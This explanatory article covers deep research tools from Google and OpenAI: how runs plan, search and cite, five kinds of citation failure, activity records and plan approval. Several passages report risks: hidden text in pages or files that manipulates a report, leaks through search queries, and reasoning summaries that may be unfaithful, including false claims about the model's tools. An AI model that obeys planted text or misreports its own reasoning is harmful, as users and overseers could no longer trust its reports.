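# Deep research tools as the first mass-market unattended AI agents

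## How a deep research run works and how its citations can fail

A deep research tool is an AI product that answers a question by searching the web, reading many pages over several steps and writing a report with citations. Google released one in December 2024 and OpenAI in February 2025, and Perplexity, xAI and Anthropic have since built their own. The companies offer these tools for market analysis, literature reviews and choosing a car. The report usually arrives within half an hour, with headings, tables and often dozens of links, and the user may not have seen any of the work behind it. How far a reader can trust the report depends on what they can check afterwards, which depends on how the tool put it together.

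### A chat answer and a run

In an ordinary chatbot, a language model, the program that produces the text, writes a reply in one pass within seconds, using patterns it learned in training. Many chatbots can also do a quick search first. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes that kind of search as pulling recent information from the web and returning a short summary with links.

A run is everything a deep research tool does from the user's question to the finished report. Google's developer page *Gemini Deep Research agent* explains that the tool plans, searches, reads and repeats before it outputs a report, whereas a standard model just generates its output. Google estimates that a typical question takes about 80 searches. It says most runs should finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is 60 minutes.

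This repetition makes the tool an agent. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool call is one action by the model outside its own text, such as searching, opening a page or running code. The result comes back to the model, which picks the next call. A person using a chat can read each answer before asking for the next, but in a deep research run the model may make dozens of choices in a row, many of them based on earlier ones, before anyone reads the report.

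A deep research run is unattended, meaning it goes ahead without a person approving or watching each step, though a person may be able to check on it or interrupt it. OpenAI told users in its launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), that they could step away and wait for a notification. Google says in *Gemini Deep Research* that users can turn off their computers during a run. OpenAI now lets users follow a run live and redirect it, but they get a report even if they never look.

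### One question through the loop

The academic survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. An example makes the stages easier to follow. Suppose a school governor asks whether banning phones in schools improves exam results. (The run below is invented, and so are the studies and web pages in it.)

The tool may begin with a clarifying question, such as which age group or countries to cover. It then proposes a research plan, a list of the sub-questions or steps it will work through. Here the plan might cover which countries have bans, who has measured the effect, and whether the effect differs between groups of pupils. Google and OpenAI both let the user edit the plan. This is the easiest time to correct a run, since a sub-question missing from the plan may never come up again. The tool can also reword the question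 at this stage. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes an intermediate model in ChatGPT that rewrites the user's question into a longer, more detailed prompt for the model that does the research.

Next, the model writes a search query, and the search engine returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The model opens only some of the results. This is the start of source selection, the tool's choice of which pages to find, open, rely on and leave out. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes three web actions: searching, opening a page, and looking for text within a page. In the phone-ban run, the model opens a newspaper story about a national evaluation, follows the link to the evaluation itself, and looks for "mathematics" inside it. It could instead have relied on the newspaper story or on the two-line extract in the search results.

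The evaluation is 90 pages long, and the model has nine more documents to read. All of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work from at once. The window holds the question, the instructions, the pages opened so far and the model's own earlier writing. Window sizes vary, and Google gives its tool a million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Even when the window is large, models recall material less accurately as it fills, as Anthropic explains.

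Engineers have several ways around this limit. The model can store notes outside the window. In Anthropic's account of its own research system, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. A system can also summarise everything in a nearly full window and start a new window from the summary, a step called compaction. Or a lead agent can hand sub-questions to subagents, which are further copies of a model with their own windows. A subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens and send back a summary of one or two thousand.

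All of these methods replace a page with a shorter text about it. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop a detail that turns out to matter later. Suppose the evaluation found that maths results rose among the lowest-attaining pupils and did not change for anyone else, but the note reads "national evaluation: bans raise maths results". If the model never reopens the evaluation, everything it writes on the subject will come from that note.

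Between tool calls, the model writes out its reasoning about what it has found, what is missing and where sources disagree, and uses this to choose the next search. The user rarely sees this text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that developers cannot see the reasoning of the company's models, although they pay for it and it takes up room in the context window. The user may instead get a reasoning summary, a short account of the full text. Reasoning summaries, the list of steps taken and the list of pages opened make up the activity record, which is whatever the product shows the user about a run.

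No fixed rule determines when the evidence is sufficient. Google's tool continues until the model judges that it has gathered enough or reaches the time limit, and developers using OpenAI's research models can cap the number of tool calls. In the phone-ban run, the model stops after finding three studies that agree. It misses a larger study on the second page of the search results that found no effect.

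Then the model writes the report from whatever is in its context window, and the system attaches the citations. In OpenAI's format, a citation includes the web address, the page title and where the link belongs in the report. Anthropic's research tool has separate subagents for searching and for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. In either design, the citation links a passage to a web address, but it does not guarantee that the passage came from that page or that the claim appears there.

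### Five citation failures, and omission

The governor's report comes back with 40 links. A link can go wrong in five ways:

1. The address never existed. The report links to a "final evaluation" on the education ministry's website, at an address the ministry never used.
2. The page no longer opens. The report links to a school district's results, which the district deleted when it redesigned its website.
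3. The page is off the topic. The link opens a ministry page about school meals.
4. The page is on the topic but does not support the claim. The report states that bans raised maths results for all pupils, and the evaluation it cites found a rise only among the lowest-attaining.
5. The page supports the claim but is a poor source. The report states that bans raise results by a fifth and cites a company that sells phone lockers, whose website does make that claim, without data.

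A reader who clicks on a dead link gets an error message whether the page has disappeared or never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separate the two cases by looking up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and they call the address stale, which suggests that the tool found a real page. If it has no copy, they classify the address as hallucinated, which suggests that the model made it up. The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the page never existed.

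A report can also cite a journal article that nobody wrote, with a plausible title and plausible authors but no link. An invented reference is a citation to a work or web address that never existed. Rao and colleagues also mention fabricated quotations, where the page is real but the quoted words do not appear on it. In the list above, these are failures of support.

Some websites block automated visitors or charge for access, so a program that checks links may record a failure for a page that a subscriber could open in an ordinary browser.

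*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scores each citation separately on whether the link works, whether the page is on the topic of the claim, and whether the page supports the facts in the claim. A citation supports a claim when a reader can find the substance of the claim on the cited page. The fourth failure is easy to miss because a citation can pass the first two checks and still fail the third. A reader who clicks through to the evaluation sees a serious document about phone bans and exam results, and most people would stop there. To find the error, the reader has to locate the passage on mathematics and compare it with the sentence in the report. The reader also has to decide which sentences the citation covers, which is not obvious when a single link stands at the end of a paragraph.

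A citation to a poor source passes all three of those checks, but the claim may still be false. OpenAI conceded at launch that its tool may struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour. In its sample instructions for developers, it favours original papers over secondary summaries, and official websites over aggregators, which collect other people's material. A fixed list of good websites would not solve this, because a source's quality depends on the claim. The locker company, for example, is a good source for the price of its lockers.

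An omission leaves no citation to check. The governor's report, for example, leaves out the large study that found no effect. All 40 of its links could work and lead to respectable, relevant sources that support the claims they are cited for, and the report would still be misleading. Omissions can happen at almost any point in the loop: the plan may leave out a sub-question, or the model may not open a search result, lose a finding during compaction, or read a page and not use it in the report.

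### Output review and process review

There are two broad ways to check a report. Output review means checking the finished report and its citations, without the record of how the tool made it. Process review means checking the searches, the pages read and the intermediate judgments behind the report. Users mostly hear about output review. OpenAI's training page for users, also called *Deep research*, suggests watching a run's progress, but its advice for the finished report is to validate key claims and inspect citations. In principle the two reviews can find the following:

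| Failure | Output review | Process review |
|---|---|---|
| Address never existed | Yes: the link is dead and no archive has a copy, though archives have gaps | Yes: the address is in none of the search results or pages opened |
| Page no longer opens | Yes | Can confirm that the model opened the page, and recover the text if the record kept it |
| Page off the topic | Yes, by opening it | Yes, and may reveal where the mix-up began |
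| On the topic, no support | Yes, by comparing page and claim closely | Yes, by the same comparison, and may reveal the note or summary that changed the finding |
| Poor source | Yes, if the reviewer can judge sources in the field | Yes, and may reveal better pages that the model passed over |
| Omission | Only if the reviewer already knows what is missing | In part: neglected sub-questions and discarded pages, but not pages that no search returned |

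So a reviewer who patiently checks the output can catch all five citation failures but cannot tell from it what caused them. The governor who finds the error about mathematics does not learn whether the model misread the evaluation, relied on the newspaper story or worked from a bad note, and each of these faults would need a different fix.

Reviewing the output also misses pages that influenced the report but don't appear in it. Google warns developers that its tool may encounter malicious web pages and recommends reviewing the citations to verify the sources. This helps if the malicious page is cited, but a page can steer the model towards some sources and away from others without being cited.

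Process review can only be as good as the record. A list of opened pages does not show which ones the model relied on. A reasoning summary condenses a text the user cannot read, so it may omit the judgment that mattered. Someone also still has to read the sources, because the record can confirm that the model opened the evaluation but not what the evaluation found about mathematics.

Either kind of review takes time, and a study of citation errors may cover thousands of links, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's work. A typical judge receives a claim and the text of the cited page, and returns 1 if the page supports the claim and 0 if it does not. Onweller and colleagues use model judges to check whether the page is on topic and whether it supports the claim, and an ordinary program to check whether the link works. Known biases of model judges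 include favoring longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output. To limit these biases, Onweller and colleagues gave their judges narrow scoring rules and reviewed 50 to 100 of the support judgments by hand.

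## Google's Gemini Deep Research and the agents that came before it

On 11 December 2024 Google added Deep Research to Gemini, its AI assistant. At first it was available only to subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version, in English and in a web browser. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, described a process that has changed little since. The user enters a question, and Gemini replies with a research plan for the user to revise or approve. Gemini then browses the web for a few minutes, choosing each search based on what it has already found, and writes a report with links to its sources. The user can export the report to Google Docs or ask about it in the same chat.

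According to Engadget's *Google's Gemini Deep Research tool is here*, Aarush Selvan, a product manager on the Gemini team, previewed the tool for a reporter by asking for scholarship programs for students who want to enter public service. Gemini proposed a plan before answering. Citron wrote that the tool does the hard work "under your supervision". The user supervised at the start by approving the plan, and the run needed nothing more from them after that.

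### How Google built it

In their talk *How Deep Research Works*, Sridhar and Selvan (2025) explained the design to engineers. Chatbots tended to answer hard questions with advice on how to find the answer. The team's test question was how to get an athletic scholarship for shot put, and typical replies were to talk to coaches, find out how far you need to throw and keep your grades up. The team wanted answers to give the required distances and grades, so they let the model browse for longer. They set a budget of about five minutes, and Selvan joked that this was because "we don't have the chips" for more.

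Five minutes is a long wait in a chat window, and most questions to Gemini aren't worth it. The team put the research plan on a card with a start button, partly to warn users that the next step would be slower and partly to let them redirect the research. During the run, the screen listed the websites Gemini was browsing, and users could open them while they waited. Some users tried to get the number of websites as high as they could and reached the thousands, though that number is a poor measure of a report's quality.

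The finished report came with two lists, one of the sources Gemini had read and one of the sources it had used. Readers can check for some omissions by looking through the pages Gemini read but didn't use and considering whether any should have changed the conclusion. A page that appeared in the search results but that Gemini never opened would be on neither list. The app now also has what Google calls a thinking panel, which shows the model's findings so far and its planned next steps.

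Much of the engineering went into planning during the run. The model has to work out which sub-questions it can research at the same time and which depend on earlier answers, and revise its plan as results come in. In the shot-put example, it had found the qualifying standards for Division I, the top level of American college sport, and still needed those for Divisions II and III. In another example, a search for the best roller coaster for kids turned up a list of the top ten roller coasters that didn't mention children. If the model relied on that page, its citation would be on topic but would not support the claim.

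Sridhar also described a question about the cost of a scuba certificate, where one website listed the course requirements and another gave the prices, so the model had to combine them. A correct total can look unsupported to a reader who checks each link separately, because neither page states it.

A run involves many calls to models and other services, and some of them will fail. Google built a task manager that keeps a shared record of progress, so the system can recover from a failed call without restarting the run. Because that record doesn't depend on the user's browser, the user can leave and pick up the report later on another device. Citron hadn't mentioned leaving in the launch post, but Sridhar expected more and more people to submit a question and "walk away".

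Google combined its million-token context window with a searchable store for older material. In the version Sridhar described, the system keeps the most detail about the current and previous research tasks and reduces older ones to selected notes that the model can look up. The model also critiques its own draft several times before finishing. Google says these critiques are meant to improve clarity and detail, which is different from checking every claim against the page it cites.

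### Free users and newer models

The first version ran on the Gemini 1.5 Pro model. On 13 March 2025, Google moved Deep Research to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and opened it to free users, according to its *Release Notes* (2026). The new model reasoned in text before each step and was cheaper to run, which made the wider release possible. Free users could run it a few times a month, in more than 45 languages, according to Google's *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost*.

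On 20 May 2025 Google made the tool available to everyone on Gemini 2.5 Flash and let users add their own files as sources. In November it added Gmail, Google Drive and Google Chat as sources (*Gemini Deep Research can now connect to your Gmail, Docs, Drive*, 2025). A company can now ask for a report on a rival's product that draws on the company's own strategy documents and email threads as well as the web. Readers outside the company may be unable to check the parts that came from private sources.

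At the end of November 2026, Google's product page for Deep Research still named Gemini 3 as its model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026) had announced on 13 October that paying subscribers could use the newer Gemini 4 Argon in the app, but that doesn't establish that Deep Research runs on it. The model can also depend on the subscription. Google's help page *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* offers every user the "Thinking" option for reports and reserves "Pro" for subscribers. A test of Gemini Deep Research therefore applies to a particular model at a particular date, and results from early 2025 may not hold for today's product.

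According to the help page, a report usually takes 5 to 10 minutes, up from the five-minute budget of the original. Users can find past reports only if they have left the Keep Activity setting on.

### The developer version, step by step

In December 2025 Google released a version for developers, who can build it into their own products through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. 9to5Google reported that Google had trained it to search using reinforcement learning over many steps, meaning that the model tries whole sequences of actions and training strengthens the ones that turn out well. Google replaced that release in April 2026. A basic run of the current version goes like this:

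1. The developer's program sends a question and names the research agent. It has to request background execution, because a run usually lasts longer than an ordinary request can stay open. It also has to let Google store the interaction.
2. Google's server immediately returns an identification number for the run, while the agent starts work.
3. The program polls for a result, which means that it keeps asking whether the run has finished. In Google's basic example it asks every ten seconds until the answer is "completed" or "failed".
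4. When the run is complete, the program collects a record divided into steps and takes the report from it.

The basic sample code in Python and JavaScript prints only the text of the last step, which is the report. Google does not explain on that page what the earlier steps contain. A longer sample, for reports with charts, goes through every step but keeps only the text and images in the model's output. Developers often start from sample code, and one who used the basic version unchanged would give customers a report with no activity record.

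Two settings, both off by default, can let the user see more. One is plan approval, which Google calls collaborative planning. When it is on, the agent returns a research plan and waits. The program can send back changes as many times as the user likes, and the agent replies with a new plan each time. The program has to switch the setting off to start the research. Schmid (2026), in *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API*, warns that a message saying "go ahead" won't start the report while the setting is on.

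The other setting controls reasoning summaries and defaults to "none". A developer who changes it to "auto" can receive the summaries over a live connection during the run. Google warns that otherwise the connection may deliver only the final result. Someone using the Gemini app gets a plan with an edit button, while someone using another company's product built on the same kind of agent may type a question and see nothing until the report arrives.

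Google also sells the agent to businesses through its cloud service. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* requires developers to run the agent in the background and receive live updates, and allows each run 120 minutes, twice the limit in the ordinary developer version. If the connection drops, the developer's program can reconnect and replay every update from the beginning, which would help someone reviewing the process. But Google stores questions and output for seven days by default, so a company that wants a permanent record needs to save its own copy. This version also treats each question separately and can't refer back to an earlier exchange, which the plan approval described above requires.

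In the ordinary developer version, users can ask follow-up questions about a finished report. Google's sample code sends these questions to Gemini 4 Argon, while the April research agents run on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a user asks why the report relied on a particular study, the model that answers will not be the one that chose the study. Its answer may be a sensible interpretation of the stored material, but it doesn't record how the original decision was made.

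On its page, Google advises developers to tell the agent how to handle missing data. For example, a developer can tell it to say that 2025 figures are unavailable or are projections, instead of estimating them. Someone reading the agent's report can't tell whether the developer gave it such an instruction.

Google's safety advice covers private files as well as malicious web pages. An uploaded document could contain hidden text written to manipulate the report, so Google recommends using only files from trusted sources. It also urges caution about giving the agent sensitive internal data and web access in the same run, because the agent could leak the data, for instance by putting a confidential figure into a search query. Reviewing the citations, as Google advises, would not catch such a leak, since it would happen during the run and might leave no trace in the report.

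### Deep Research and Deep Research Max

The April 2026 release comes in two versions. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, describe the standard one as suited to products where a person is waiting, and Max as suited to background work. Google's estimates for each run are as follows:

| | Deep Research | Deep Research Max |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | About 80 | Up to about 160 |
| Text going into the model | About 250,000 tokens | Up to about 900,000 tokens |
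| Text the model writes | About 60,000 tokens | Up to about 80,000 tokens |
| Cost | $1 to $3 | $3 to $7 |

Max takes in more than three times as much text but writes only a third more, so it condenses its material much further. The input figures exceed the amount of new text because the model reprocesses much of the same text at later steps. Google estimates that 50% to 70% of the input is cached, or saved from earlier processing.

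The output figure of 60,000 tokens is very roughly 45,000 English words, and Selvan described the reports as thousands of words long. Most of what the model writes is therefore probably reasoning, search queries and other working text that the user doesn't see. The full text would be as long as a short book, so some kind of summary is hard to avoid even if the company is willing to show everything.

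Haas and Tadepalli suggest using Max for a nightly job that starts automatically and has reports on possible investments ready for a team of analysts by morning. No one would have to start the job or step in while it runs. They concede that Google's December release "frequently overlooked" important nuances, and write that Max picks these up and consults significantly more sources. Their evidence includes an internal comparison by Google, so it is hard to know how large the improvement is.

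Published scores improved a great deal. 9to5Google reported that the December agent scored 59.2% on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of more than 1,000 online research tasks. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches AI research agents powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives a score of 85.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* advises caution with Google's figures and criticises their presentation as not transparent. BrowseComp tests whether a model can locate facts that are hard to find, so a tool could score very well and still cite the wrong page for a sentence in a long report.

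### Was it the first?

Google says it "pioneered the Deep Research product category" in December 2024. AI agents had been around for well over a year by then, and some wrote reports. Whether Google released the first mass-market unattended agent depends on whether any earlier agent was offered to the general public, usable without technical skill, and able to finish while the user was away.

AutoGPT made the idea famous. Toran Bruce Richards published it in March 2023 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The user gave it a goal, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model chose one action after another, such as searching the web or writing a file. Anyone could download it, but they had to install it from a command line and connect it to an OpenAI account that charged for use. By default, it asked the user for permission before every action. A continuous mode removed this step, but the program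 could then get stuck in a loop and keep adding charges.

Devin, from the startup Cognition, is a closer rival by launch date. Cognition announced it as an AI software engineer in March 2024 and opened it to customers on 10 December 2024, one day before Google's launch, with prices starting at $500 a month. Any company could buy it, and an engineer could assign it a task in a workplace chat, leave it to work unattended, and return later to find the code written. But its customers were engineering teams, and only someone who could read code could judge its work.

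STORM is the strongest challenge to Google's claim. Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University presented the system, which writes long, Wikipedia-style articles with citations, in 2024. It reads articles on related subjects to find different perspectives on a topic, then simulates a writer with each perspective questioning an expert who answers from web sources. It uses these conversations to outline and write the article. The researchers released the code and a free online demonstration where people could enter a topic without programming.

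| | Open to the general public | No technical skill needed | Can finish while the user is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT (2023) | Yes, as free code | No | Only in continuous mode, and unreliably |
| Devin (2024) | Yes, from $500 a month | No | Yes |
| STORM (2024) | Yes, as a free research demonstration | Yes, on the website | Largely: it needs no approval between steps |
| Gemini Deep Research (December 2024) | Yes, by subscription | Yes | Yes, after plan approval |

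On a literal reading, STORM met most of these conditions months before Google did. Gemini Deep Research was not the first AI agent, or the first system to research a question on the web and write a cited report. But Google was the first, at least among these four, to put such a system into an ordinary consumer product that a company sold and supported. Selvan gave the price of access as 20 dollars, a fraction of Devin's. The term "mass-market" fits even better from March 2025, when people could use Gemini Deep Research for free, though OpenAI had launched its own deep research tool by then.

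### What plan approval controls

By default, AutoGPT asks the user to approve every action. This gives the user a veto over each one, but few people would sit through approving 80 searches one by one. Google's plan card asks for approval once, before the research begins, so most of the user's control comes from that one decision.

Editing the plan gives users control over the scope of the research. Popular Science's *How to use Google Deep Research to save hours of time* explains that users click to edit the plan, ask in the chat for new areas or more attention to existing ones, and get a revised plan after each suggestion. The school governor with the question about phone bans could ask for results broken down by pupils' earlier attainment, or add a section on countries that tried a ban and dropped it. Separately, users can choose which services Gemini draws on, but not which individual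 websites. For example, they can turn off Google Search and have Gemini work only from their own files and email.

The user approves the plan but not the searches, which the model writes as it goes. The model also chooses on its own which results to open, which of two conflicting studies to rely on, and when to stop reading. The governor could ask for a preference for official evaluations over news stories, but would have to check afterwards whether Gemini had followed it. Even the list of sub-questions can change, because the tool adjusts its next step based on what it finds. Google's design depends on this flexibility, which allowed the model to detect that its page about roller coasters left out children.

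Another limitation is that the user approves the plan before anyone has looked at the evidence, when they know least about what a good plan would contain. The governor might approve a sensible list of sub-questions without knowing that a large study had found no effect, and Gemini might then carry out every item and miss the study. The governor could notice this from the thinking panel and the list of websites, but only if they were still watching or came back to look.

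## OpenAI's deep research and what its activity record shows

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025, less than eight weeks after Google released its tool. At first, users had no plan to approve. ChatGPT might ask a clarifying question or two, and then it worked for 5 to 30 minutes while the user did something else. A sidebar summarised the steps taken and the sources used, and the user got a notification when the report was ready. OpenAI promised that every report would be "fully documented, with clear citations and a summary of its thinking", which would make it easy to verify. Users had little control over a run but could review it afterwards, though the value of that review depends on what the record contains.

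### Training a model to browse

The first version of deep research ran on an early form of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had not yet released, which it adapted for browsing and data analysis. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how the company created new browsing tasks to train the model, which practised searching, clicking, scrolling, reading files and running Python code. Some tasks had a single correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. A second model graded the responses, and reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour that earned good grades.

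IT Brief Australia reported an example from Zhiqing Sun, one of the project's two research leads. When asked to analyse medal data from the Tokyo Olympics, the model alternated between reasoning, searching and processing the data with code. It had learned from the grades it received in training when to search again, go back or stop, and no one had scripted the sequence.

The model presumably learned which sources to rely on in the same way. The system card doesn't say whether the grader opened the cited pages and checked the claims against them. If the grader didn't, a response with the right answer and a careless citation could have earned full marks.

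### A "verified answer" with limitations

At launch, OpenAI contrasted a quick summary from GPT-4o, a model for ordinary conversation, with the "well-documented, verified answer" that deep research would produce. "Verified" normally means that somebody has checked the answer, but no person reads a deep research report before it reaches the user.

Further down the same page, OpenAI warned that the tool can invent facts, draw wrong inferences and mistake rumours for authoritative information, and that it often fails to convey how uncertain it is. This last problem makes the others harder to deal with, because readers can't tell from the wording which claims to check first.

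The system card includes results from BBQ, a test that looks for stereotyping by asking questions about people. Some of the questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The deep research model was right on 95% of the questions that had a clear answer but only 63% of the ambiguous ones, where OpenAI's earlier o1 model scored 96%. OpenAI says the lower score is because deep research was much less likely to choose "unknown". A model that picks an answer when the evidence is missing may well do the same in a research report, though answering multiple-choice questions is a very different task.

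Deep research invented less than its predecessors. On PersonQA, a set of questions about facts such as who someone's children are, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 13%, against 20% for o1 and 30% for GPT-4o. OpenAI considers the 13% an overestimate, because some of the answers in the test set were out of date. But a long report contains many more claims than a PersonQA answer, so even a low rate could leave several errors in it.

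The other launch scores are now mainly of historical interest. The model got 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for o1. It averaged 67% on GAIA, a set of real-world questions whose answers had leaked so widely that OpenAI blocked several websites during the test. On OpenAI's own expert-level research tasks, the pass rate rose as the model made more tool calls, but the scale on the charts ends at 20% or 25%, so the model must have failed most of the tasks.

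OpenAI widened access quickly. At launch, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use the tool, for up to 100 runs a month. On 25 February OpenAI added the $20 Plus plan with 10 runs and raised Pro to 120, according to *Deep research System Card* (Willison, 2025). On 24 April it raised Plus to 25 and Pro to 250, and gave free users 5. To afford this, OpenAI introduced a lighter version based on a smaller model, o4-mini. Users switched to it automatically once they had used up their runs on the full version, so one person's reports in the same month could come from different models.

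### The record of one run

The launch page included sample reports, two of them with activity records. The fuller record is for a question from a researcher who wanted to start measuring mixed-gas sorption, which here means the uptake of a gas mixture by a glassy polymer (a rigid plastic). The researcher asked how single-gas and mixed-gas sorption differ, how the "dual-mode" model predicts mixed-gas sorption, and where the predictions go wrong. The researcher also asked the tool to include equations and use only open sources available as of 1 October 2024. OpenAI estimated that the run saved four hours of work.

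In the dual-mode model, a polymer takes up gas in two ways. Some of the gas dissolves in the dense material, in proportion to the pressure, and some fills microscopic holes until there is no room left. With simplified symbols, the report's equation for a single gas is:

C = kp + Hbp / (1 + bp)

C is the concentration of gas in the polymer and p is the pressure. Researchers estimate the other three properties from measurements: k is how readily the gas dissolves, H is the capacity of the holes, and b is the gas's affinity for them. In a mixture, the gases compete for the same holes. The denominator becomes 1 plus the sum of bp for every gas present, so adding a second gas reduces the uptake of the first.

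The activity record for this run, which survives in a PDF copy of the page that OpenAI hosts, has 28 reasoning summaries, each with a heading and one to three sentences. It also marks 26 tool calls, nine as "search action" and 17 as "browse action", without giving a query, page title or address for any of them.

Elsewhere on the page OpenAI calls this kind of text "Chain-of-Thought messages", which suggests that it is the model's own reasoning. But according to the system card, a different model, o3-mini, summarises the reasoning for ChatGPT users, and its summaries may not be faithful. Even the full reasoning wouldn't be a reliable log, because outside testers working with OpenAI found cases where it contained false statements about which tools the model could use.

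A specialist could check the report's equation for mixtures against a textbook but couldn't tell from this record where the tool got it. Early in the run, the tool finds an article from the publisher MDPI that is "probably open access". It has trouble with two of the equations, which "might be images", and considers trying the PDF or looking for earlier papers. It then finds what is likely another copy of the same article. Three browse marks follow, which could stand for three pages or three attempts at one page. Later summaries mention two extracts from search results that describe the model for mixtures. The equation in the report might come from the article, one of those extracts or the AI model's training.

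Another claim matters more to someone planning experiments. According to the report, several different combinations of k, H and b can fit the measurements for a single gas almost equally well but give very different predictions for a mixture. For the effect on predictions for carbon dioxide and methane, the report cites only an unnamed "one study". In the record, this problem first appears in the twentieth summary. The eighteenth mentions a page on a US Environmental Protection Agency website, and the nineteenth is a general summary about sorption. A browse mark follows each of them. The study could be on either page, or the model could have read about it earlier. The researcher can tell roughly when the model picked up the point, but doesn't have the study's title to look it up.

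One step in the activity record covers only the choice of citations. It describes the model as "leaning on" sources 3, 20, 22 and 21 "for their clear insights" into the subject. These numbers refer to a list that OpenAI didn't publish. The list presumably had at least 22 entries, and the record includes no reason for passing over the rest. The report ends with five source labels, such as "limitations of DMS model", that have no authors, titles or links, although the PDF preserves links from other parts of the page.

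| What a reader might want to reconstruct | What the published record contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The searches | Nine marks, in order, and hints about some of the topics | The queries and the results |
| The pages opened | 17 marks and a few partial names, such as "MDPI 2019" and "Vopicka 2014" | Full titles and addresses, and whether each page loaded |
| Problems with reading | Signs of trouble with equations, a PDF and a university repository | Whether the model ever read the missing material |
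| The sources rejected | Almost nothing | Which results the model passed over, and why |
| The citations chosen | Four numbers and a phrase of praise | The works behind the numbers, and a comparison with the others |
| The basis for each claim | Occasional clues from the order of the steps | A link between a page and a sentence |

The record is still useful for seeing what the model considered but left out of its report. One summary describes measurements on a polymer called 6FDA-mPDA and notes that competition between gases isn't the only cause of a decline in "permeability selectivity", a measure of how well a membrane separates gases. The finished report mentions neither the polymer nor the decline. This may have been reasonable, since the question was about uptake.

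Other summaries make the run look more purposeful than it probably was. One describes the model considering how a search phrase about dual-mode equations might relate to superconducting cables, with the comment that this "shows potential for connecting concepts across fields". More likely, the search engine matched the words "dual mode" and returned an irrelevant result. A reader who could see the query and results could check this within seconds.

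Seeing the queries would also help readers notice omissions, since, as Willison points out, some details never show up in the tool's searches. A specialist who could read the nine queries might notice that none of them used the standard term for a rival model. Nobody can judge from nine identical marks whether the search was thorough.

### Whether the live product shows more

OpenAI made this sample for a launch page, so it may have removed details users could see in ChatGPT. The sidebar, for instance, listed sources as well as steps. Today a finished report opens in a fullscreen view with a table of contents, a section for the sources used and an activity history showing how the research progressed. OpenAI doesn't say on its help page whether the history includes search queries, or pages the model opened and then rejected.

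A journalist's test suggests that the current record can be more informative than the sample. TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses* describes a run on social media use among people aged 35 to 50. None of the main sources used that age group, and the activity log recorded the model's decision to use the closest groups available: 35–54 from the British regulator Ofcom, 35–44 and 45–54 from DataReportal, and 30–49 and 50–64 from the Pew Research Center. That decision affects every figure in the comparison, and some of the Pew figures include people in their early sixties. The final report also disclosed the mismatch, so a careful reader would have learned of it without the log.

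Developers who run OpenAI's research models through an API get a fuller record, which lists the tool calls and includes any code the model ran. A simplified log in OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep Research*, also includes the wording of each search. The guide suggests that developers may want to display this material to users and review it periodically. As with Google's agent, how much of the record anyone sees depends on what developers build. OpenAI's JavaScript sample code prints the whole response, while the Python version prints only the report.

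OpenAI's systems can evidently produce a readable list of searches, so the gaps in the launch sample reflect a choice about what to show. On business and university plans, OpenAI also makes details of deep research activity available through its compliance tools, so an employer may be able to examine a run more closely than the employee who started it.

### The controls since February 2026

For the first year, users had few ways to correct a run. If ChatGPT misunderstood the question, they might wait more than 20 minutes for the wrong report and then have to start again. On 10 February 2026 OpenAI released a redesign that gave users more control, and around the same time it moved the tool to the GPT-5.2 model, according to TechCity's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2*. On its help page, OpenAI now promises "the latest models" without naming one, and it lets users choose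 an older model.

ChatGPT now proposes a research plan that the user can edit, as Gemini has done from the beginning. Gemini began its research only after the user pressed a button, but when TechFinitive tried the redesigned ChatGPT, the research started automatically after a 60-second countdown if the user made no changes. A user who submits a question and steps away would therefore get a report based on a plan they hadn't read.

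Users can also list websites and either confine the research to those sites or let ChatGPT search the whole web while giving them more weight. The school governor asking about phone bans could allow only government websites and academic journals. This would exclude the company selling phone lockers, but it would also exclude a good study on a charity's website, and the governor might never learn that the study existed.

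Users can watch the run, interrupt it to change the focus, and add or remove sources. This partly solves the problem of approving a plan before seeing any evidence. A governor who notices that the early results are all about primary schools can step in before the tool writes the report. However, this only works if the governor is watching the run, and OpenAI sold the tool on the promise that people wouldn't have to watch it.

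After the run, the user can read the report next to its citations, which appear in a column on the right of the screen, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Deep Research Mode Gets a Fullscreen Document Viewer* (2026). Google's original design had separate lists for the sources Gemini had read and the sources it had used. OpenAI mentions only "sources used", so a ChatGPT user looking for evidence the report left out has to check the activity history, which may not include it. Users of either product can export the report, but a Word copy may not include the record of the run. OpenAI describes the activity history as part of the fullscreen view and doesn't mention it when discussing downloads.

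OpenAI's training page for users, *Deep Research*, also includes several sample prompts that ask the tool to point out weak or conflicting evidence, or to note which claims need checking with an expert. These precautions take little effort and may well help, but they rely on the tool to recognise its own weak claims, which OpenAI said at launch it was bad at.

### Risks from the pages it reads

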